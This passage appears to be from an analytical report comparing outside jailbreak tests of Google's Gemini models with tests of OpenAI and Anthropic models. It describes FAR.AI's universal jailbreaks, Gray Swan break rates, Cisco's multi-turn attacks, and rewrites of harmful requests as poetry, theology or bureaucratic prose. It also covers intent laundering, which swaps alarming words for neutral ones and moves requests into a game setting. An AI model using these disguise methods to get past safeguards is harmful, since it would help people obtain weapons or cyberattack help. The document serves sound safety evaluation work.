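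The most useful evidence on generalization comes from two checks without any jailbreak. The researchers sent Gemini each of the 360 requests ten times in plain form, and it complied with only one request, which was about explosives. They also asked it to classify the requests, and it labeled all 360 harmful, counting those that Google's API blocked. In chemistry, Gemini gave harmful answers to none of the 72 plain requests, but the universal jailbreaks got harmful answers to at least 54 of them. Its training to refuse those requests often failed to generalize when someone changed their form.

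### Google's filters and the model's own refusals

FAR.AI reached all four models through their developers' APIs, so the attacks faced both the model's training and any safeguards the company runs on its API. Timm and colleagues recorded how often Google's API rejected plain requests before the model generated anything. The table lists those rates with the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak using the screening method.

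| Domain | Technical requests blocked by Google's API | Openly harmful requests blocked by Google's API | Cost of a universal jailbreak for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 2.8% | 0% | $307 |
| Biological | 97.2% | 100% | more than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | $581 |

Biology was the only domain where Google's API blocked most of the openly harmful requests, and the only one where the search behind these estimates found no universal jailbreak. The API's filter is probably much of the reason, though Gemini may also have had more refusal training in biology. In the other four domains, the filter let nearly all the openly harmful requests through and was unlikely to catch disguised ones, so the results there come close to testing the model's own training.

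Each successful attack means that the model wrote a harmful answer and no filter blocked it. Gemini's training must therefore have failed at least as often as the attacks succeeded, and it may have failed more often, because filters may have caught other harmful answers.

The lack of any block on plain cyber requests is surprising, because cyberattacks were the area where Gemini 3 Pro had passed Google's alert threshold for dangerous capabilities. Google may have relied on the model to refuse, since many computer security requests are legitimate and a strict filter would hinder defenders.

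Claude Fable 5's perfect score is mostly evidence about Anthropic's filters, because Anthropic's API blocked every plain request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol also had a perfect score, and it is a better comparison with Gemini because OpenAI's API blocked plain chemistry requests at exactly the same rates as Google's. Yet none of the 1,500 attacks was universal against OpenAI's model in chemistry. The difference must come from how OpenAI trained the model or from safeguards that act after it starts to answer, and the test can't show which.

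Timm and colleagues mainly recommend adding layers around the model that monitor its reasoning and internal activity and filter its inputs and outputs. They also recommend training models to put a developer's instructions above a user's. Google's three layers of real-time protection for Gemini 4 Argon, announced in October, resemble the layers they recommend. If Argon does better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on a future version of the leaderboard, Google's layers could account for all of the improvement.

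### Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests

Outside figures on jailbreaks for the Gemini 4 generation come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker. Two of its benchmarks, both with private test items, contain jailbreak attempts, some one message long and others several, to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The reported rate is the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards.

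| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Neon about four times as often as against GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry, and about twice as often in biology. The tracker's front page gives no chemical or biological rate for Gemini 4 Argon or Gemini 4 Carbon. Neon's rates may not apply to them, because Google markets Neon as a lower-cost model with frontier-level intelligence for coding and analysis (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

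Even when the success rate is low, repeated attempts make it more likely that an attack will succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker in chemistry would need 12 for an even chance of breaking Neon and 50 for Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer, while one who keeps repeating an approach that doesn't work may never succeed. The difference between 12 and 50 matters more if the developer watches for repeated attempts and closes the account.

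How often attacks succeed depends on the attacker as well as the model. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model. An average over all attempts mixes beginners who never succeed with experts who succeed regularly, and the experts matter most for weapons risks.

Gray Swan's figures aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's. Gray Swan counts each successful attempt as a break, while FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal only if it works on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain. A model could have a 5.7% break rate and no universal jailbreak if the successes were spread across many attacks.

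### Gray Swan's independence

Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, its methodology and instructions for reporting errors alongside the tracker. Its researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and commit to publishing every result.

Gray Swan also does business with the developers it ranks. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them evaluations rigorous enough to cite in a model card. The company also sells software that attacks a customer's AI agents and software that blocks attacks while the agents run. Selling evaluations gives it a reason to please developers, and selling security software gives it a reason to make models look vulnerable. Neither incentive is evidence that the published rates are wrong.

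Gray Swan offers its findings to developers for safety training, which is a bigger problem for comparing models. If only one company in the table had trained on them, its lead could partly reflect familiarity with Gray Swan's attacks. To rule this out, a reader would need to know which companies had obtained this data, and when.

### The UK institute's account

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has attacked systems from most of the leading developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk FAR.AI published on 1 December 2025, Davies (2025) reported that his team at the institute had jailbroken every model it had tested. The team looks for universal jailbreaks that consistently produce harmful and accurate information over many exchanges.

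Davies measured robustness by how long his team needed to break a model. One model took about 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours, over 40 times as long. He called this real progress but said the metric was rough. The team broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes include almost no time spent searching for an attack. On the other hand, the team's methods improve over time, which would make newer models look weaker than they are.

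Davies found similar differences within a single model, whose safeguards took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. He attributes this to companies investing in defenses against a narrow set of requests. In FAR.AI's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro also had strong protection in biology and much less elsewhere.

Davies also compared robustness with capability, as measured by GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. His data came from a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan. The summary of the talk gives an R² of 0.097, where

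$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the robustness of model *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the robustness that a line based on capability predicts for it, and *ȳ* is the average robustness. An R² of 1 would mean capability predicted robustness perfectly, and 0 would mean it didn't help at all. The R² here is 0.097, so capability accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness between models. The correlation is positive but weak, at about 0.31.

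This counts against the hope that models will resist unfamiliar jailbreaks simply because they get better at understanding what a user wants. If that were happening, the more capable models should have been noticeably harder to jailbreak. Davies had seen no evidence that better understanding was the main cause of improvement, and credited targeted investment in separate classifiers and additional training. He didn't separate the effects of the two, so his account doesn't support any conclusion about RL. He also gave no result for Gemini.

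The three outside accounts are connected, so they corroborate one another less than independent accounts would. Davies drew on a contest run with Gray Swan and gave his talk at a FAR.AI event. But FAR.AI's own attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro don't depend on either of the other sources.

None of the three shows how many harmless requests the safeguards block. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. One of its five components tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

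### Beside Google's own statements

FAR.AI's results on plain requests are compatible with Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google reported almost no change in content violations from Gemini 3 Pro, and FAR.AI found that 3.1 Pro refused nearly every undisguised request for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The 18 and 231 universal jailbreaks don't contradict the card either, because it gives no jailbreak rate. But the card leaves too favorable an impression, since readers can easily take nearly unchanged safety scores as a sign that nothing is wrong.

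FAR.AI did not test any earlier Gemini model, so its results neither support nor undermine Google's claim that Gemini 3 Pro resisted jailbreaks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro could be far more robust than a model from 2025 and still be broken by almost half of one expert's attacks.

Google assessed how much Gemini 3.1 Pro could help someone build weapons and concluded that the model fell short of the level of severe risk. FAR.AI measured how easily an attacker can get information for building weapons out of the model, but not how much that information would help. If Google is right about how much the model can help, a successful jailbreak is less dangerous than FAR.AI's counts suggest.

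For Gemini 4, Gray Swan's break rates for Neon don't contradict what Punto Informatico reported about Argon's refusals and the rise in blocked prompts. Neon is a different model, and a safeguard can block more prompts than its predecessor while still missing about one attack in seventeen. The rates would conflict with Google's account only if Argon's were similar and Google had meant that Argon reliably refuses such requests under attack. An outside test of Argon would show whether its rates are similar.

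Google and FAR.AI disagree about why jailbreaks still work. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro called them an open research problem. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI says that closing the gaps it found requires no scientific breakthrough and that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version before publication and invited factual corrections, but the published report includes no reply from Google. FAR.AI has the better argument for these 1,500 attacks, because none of them was a universal jailbreak against the models of two of Google's competitors. Google's description fits attacks by skilled people who adapt to their target, since Davies and his team had broken every system they tried.

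## Outside tests with longer conversations and changed writing styles

In FAR.AI's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every plain request for help with weapons or cyberattacks but answered many of the same requests in disguise. Other groups have measured how far the attack success rate (ASR) rises when the harmful aim stays the same and its form changes. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, call this difference the Resilience Gap:

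$$\text{gap}=\text{safe rate}_{\text{plain}}-\text{safe rate}_{\text{changed}}=\text{ASR}_{\text{changed}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{plain}}$$

If plain harmful requests succeed 5% of the time and disguised ones 65%, the gap is 60 points. A model that refused because it recognized the harm would have a gap near zero, so a wide gap suggests that refusals depend on features of the plain version, such as its wording or length. Outsiders have no closer measure of generalization than this gap, because the low plain rate shows that the model already refuses requests with the same aim when they are undisguised.

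Goel and colleagues built their test for MLCommons, an industry consortium, based on its AILuminate collection of harmful prompts. They tested only unnamed open-weight models, so they give no figure for Gemini. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models scored well on AILuminate in normal use, but safety fell for every model tested with jailbreaks.

### Single prompts and whole conversations

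Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked 15 closed models in two ways. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 separate prompts. In the multi-turn test, each model faced about 470 attacks in which the attacker held a conversation and adapted to the model's answers, for example by rewording a refused request, splitting up a task or escalating gradually. Every model has a rate for each test, so the design is paired by model.

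| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the largest rise of the 15 models. The sample is big enough to rule out chance. Even if all the attacks within a conversation shared one outcome, the margin of error on Gemini's multi-turn rate would be only about nine points.

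The attack success rate rose ninefold for GPT-5.4 and fourfold for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.4 still stopped most attacks because its rate started near zero, while nearly three in four attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro.

Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn attacks must differ in their aims or difficulty as well as in length, because Nova Lite's ASR was almost 35 points lower in the multi-turn test. An attacker in a conversation can always open with the best single prompt available, so if both tests had pursued the same aims with equal skill, no model should have done much better in the multi-turn test. Some of Gemini's rise in ASR may also come from these differences in aims or difficulty.

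The single-turn prompts were already adversarial. Some used impersonation or gentle paraphrase, so Gemini's 18.10% isn't a rate for plain requests. The rise might have been larger if the comparison had started from plain requests.

Google may never have trained Gemini to refuse some of the attacks' aims. Across the 15 models, about half of the multi-turn attacks in the categories "forest exploitation" and "branded content" succeeded, and neither category clearly falls under Google's safety policies. Cisco also took the success labels from its existing dataset without rechecking them. Cisco has a commercial reason to make models in general look vulnerable, but that doesn't explain why Gemini did so much worse than GPT-5.4 or Claude.

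### The same requests in verse

Comparing each prompt with its own rewritten version avoids most of these problems. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 1,200 AILuminate prompts as poems. The model had to preserve each request without making it more harmful. The researchers then checked that each poem still belonged to the same category of harm and discarded the fewer than 1% that didn't. Each of 25 models received every prompt once in prose and once in verse.

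| Developer | ASR in prose | ASR in verse | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% | 3.12 |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% | 6.95 |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% | 23.11 |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% | 56.91 |
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% | 62.15 |

The rates for Google's three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, each rose by between 56 and 58 percentage points, with Pro going from 10.15% to 66.73%. The poems contained no optimized text and weren't adapted to any model, so a change of style alone defeated most of Gemini's refusals. The small rises for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show that a model can understand a poem and still refuse the request in it.

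### Theology, bureaucracy and other styles

The same research group then tried a wider range of styles in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026). They again started from AILuminate prompts and had a language model rewrite them in five ways, including as a theological debate, as bureaucratic prose and as a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Each rewrite was supposed to keep the harmful goal and its category and change only the style. The researchers put each rewrite into a template that asks the model being tested to interpret the text, so the attack combines an unfamiliar style with a distracting task.

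They relied mainly on their instructions to the rewriter to preserve intent, and they don't report having people compare the rewrites with the originals. If some rewrites lost the harmful request, the models would have had nothing harmful to refuse.

Across the 31 models tested, the original prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewrites about 55%.

| Model | ASR on rewritten prompts |
|---|---|
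| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate of all 31 models. Measured from the average starting rate of 3.84%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose by about 69 percentage points, GPT-5.4's by 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 5. These are estimates, because each model's own starting rate may differ from the average. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's starting rate was as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the poetry test, its rise was about 63 points.

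Google may allow more than AILuminate does on some of the benchmark's topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest rate, 92.7%, was for advice about elections. But its lowest rate was still 50.0%, for child sexual exploitation, which Google's policies clearly prohibit, so policy differences can't account for most of the rise.

Surprisingly, these rewrites succeeded against Gemma 4 31B 68.4% of the time even though nobody adapted them to it, whereas Mitra's adaptive search against the same model ended with working attacks in 12.3% of its grid. The comparison is rough because the harmful requests and judges were different. But Mitra's grid used well-known strategies and encodings, and safety training is less likely to have covered scholastic theology. A model that had learned to resist familiar disguises and little else would produce this pattern.

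### Requests without alarming words

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, suspected that public test sets make models look safe because the prompts are full of words that make bad intentions obvious. The sets are also repetitive. Removing near-duplicates cut AdvBench, a widely used set, from 520 prompts to 207.

The two researchers, from the data company Labelbox, used a language model to replace the loaded words with neutral ones and move real people and institutions into an invented setting, such as a game. A judging model then assessed each answer against the original harmful intent, and an attack succeeded only if the answer was rated both unsafe and usable in the real world.

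| Prompt set | Gemini 3 Pro, original | Gemini 3 Pro, reworded | Rise in points | Average rise, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.93% | 82.61% | 80.68 | 83.68 |
| HarmBench | 11.00% | 78.50% | 67.50 | 68.55 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.35% | 86.11% | 85.76 | 84.52 |

Golchin and Wetter designed the method around AdvBench and HarmBench, and it worked just as well on StrongREJECT. With access to its failed attempts, the rewriter raised the ASR for Gemini 3 Pro on StrongREJECT to 100% after three more rounds.

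Gemini's increases were close to the average here, unlike in the poetry test. Claude Sonnet 3.7's increase on AdvBench was 77 points, so the weakness is not unique to Google's models, though several of the others, such as GPT-4o, were already old when tested.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming words largely drive refusals. Their results support this only in part, because the rewriting also changed the setting. A model might comply because the alarming words are gone or because the request seems to be about a game. Testing each change separately would show how much each one matters.

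Attackers can also change a request's form by adding images. *A Safety Report*, a 2026 comparison of leading models, found that Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers only about 60% of the time on a set of jailbreaks that combine images with text. GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 97.24% of the time across the report's adversarial tests with images.

### What the rises can show about RL

The rewritten prompts in the humanities benchmark are probably the closest outsiders have to unseen attacks on Gemini. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and Galisai and colleagues published the benchmark in April, so Google is unlikely to have trained the model on those prompts, though it could have used the group's earlier poems or other attacks that hide a request in an unusual style. For the production model, 73.2% is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of *U*, the success rate of unseen attacks in the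 four-number comparison.

*U* for the SFT-only model is unknown because none of these testers had the intermediate versions. The published results are consistent with RL having lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate, for example from 95%, but RL could also have raised it, for example from 50%, by making the model more inclined to complete difficult tasks.

The tests do rule out the stronger claim that RL, as Google used it up to early 2026, was enough to make models refuse based on a request's harmful aim. Google trained these Gemini models with both SFT and RL, yet they still complied with most harmful requests written in an unfamiliar style. OpenAI and Anthropic also use RL, and their models' attack success rates rose much less in the poetry and humanities tests. The difference between developers must come from something more specific than having an RL stage, such as the variety of the safety prompts,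 the reward or the filters.

### Lenient judges

Language models did most of the judging in these tests, and their mistakes probably widen the gap. A plain request usually gets a short refusal, which is easy to label correctly, but a request disguised as literary analysis often gets a long answer full of metaphors, which a judge could mistake for real instructions.

The humanities benchmark is especially prone to this problem. Three models voted on each answer and were told to call it unsafe when in doubt. They saw the answer but not the original request, so they couldn't check whether the answer served the original aim. Bisconti and colleagues also counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even without useful details. They call their rates a probable lower bound, which seems inconsistent with that rule. However, they collected 2,100 human labels on 600 answers and report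 strong agreement with the judges.

Judging errors would have to be very common to explain these results. If half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's flagged answers were harmless, its rate on rewritten prompts would still be about 37%, more than nine times the average for the originals. The same judges flagged only 9.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, so they didn't treat every response to a strange text as harmful. *Intent Laundering* also found very large rises under a stricter standard that required usable information. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, although its direction is well established.

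### Filters and settings

Bisconti and colleagues tested the models with each developer's default safety settings. A business that chose stricter filters might have stopped more of the attacks. Those filters matter for judging a product, but they can only hide failures of the model's own training.

The gap in ASR between plain and disguised requests is harder to interpret than the final rate, because filters can widen it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model alone answers 40% of plain requests and 60% of disguised ones, and that a filter catches nearly all the plain requests but none of the disguised ones. The measured ASR would rise from almost zero to 60%, although the model's own rate rose by only 20 points. Most of the gap would come from the filter's failure to generalize. In FAR.AI's tests, biology was the only area where Google's API blocked most plain requests, so filters probably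 explain little of Gemini's rise.

The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis addresses this problem by distinguishing refusals by the model from blocks by the API. One of its tests is adversarial, and all of them cover only harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids disputes over topics such as branded content. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own APIs and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. A difference between Gemini and Gemma on the index could therefore come from Google's filters rather than the models' training.

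The index's headline score is less useful for studying generalization because it combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones and gives refusals more weight. If refusals counted twice as much, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90, the same as a model with 90% on both. Readers need separate refusal rates for plain and adversarial requests. Cisco, Gray Swan and other partners supported the risk taxonomy published with the index, so the index isn't fully independent of the other outside tests.

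Reasoning settings can affect results as much as filters do. In Cisco's test, turning on reasoning cut the multi-turn attack success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.83 points. Golchin and Wetter ran Gemini 3 Pro with low reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have lowered its attack success rates. A higher setting wouldn't necessarily have made the model safe, since FAR.AI broke through Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards at its highest reasoning setting.

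### Newer models and published prompts

All of these results predate the Gemini 4 models. Better training, or the safeguards Google DeepMind added to Gemini 4 Argon, could have narrowed the gap. Gray Swan's break rates for Gemini 4 Neon, around 6% for chemical and biological weapons, are far below the rates for Gemini 3 models in the rewriting tests. But Gray Swan used different attacks and a narrower set of harms, so the lower rates don't show that Neon would refuse a request written as theology. Repeating the humanities benchmark on a Gemini 4 model would take little work, since the benchmark uses only about 700 rewritten prompts per model, judging by the published percentages.

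A repeat would have its own weakness, because Google could have trained newer models on the published prompts. Training on the plain prompts would lower the plain rate and widen the gap, even though the model would be no worse at handling disguises. Training on the rewrites would shrink the gap, even if the model had learned only those styles.

The results for other developers suggest that resistance to one style may not carry over fully to others. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 6.14% of the harmful poems, while its successor GPT-5.4 answered 30.2% of the humanities rewrites. For Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1 answered 5.45% of the poems and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15.6% of the rewrites. Both the models and the attacks changed between the tests, so this is weak evidence. A better test of Gemini 4 would use several unpublished styles alongside the old ones. If the rates fell for the old styles but stayed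 high for the new ones, Google would have trained the model to recognize poems and theological debates rather than the harm in them.
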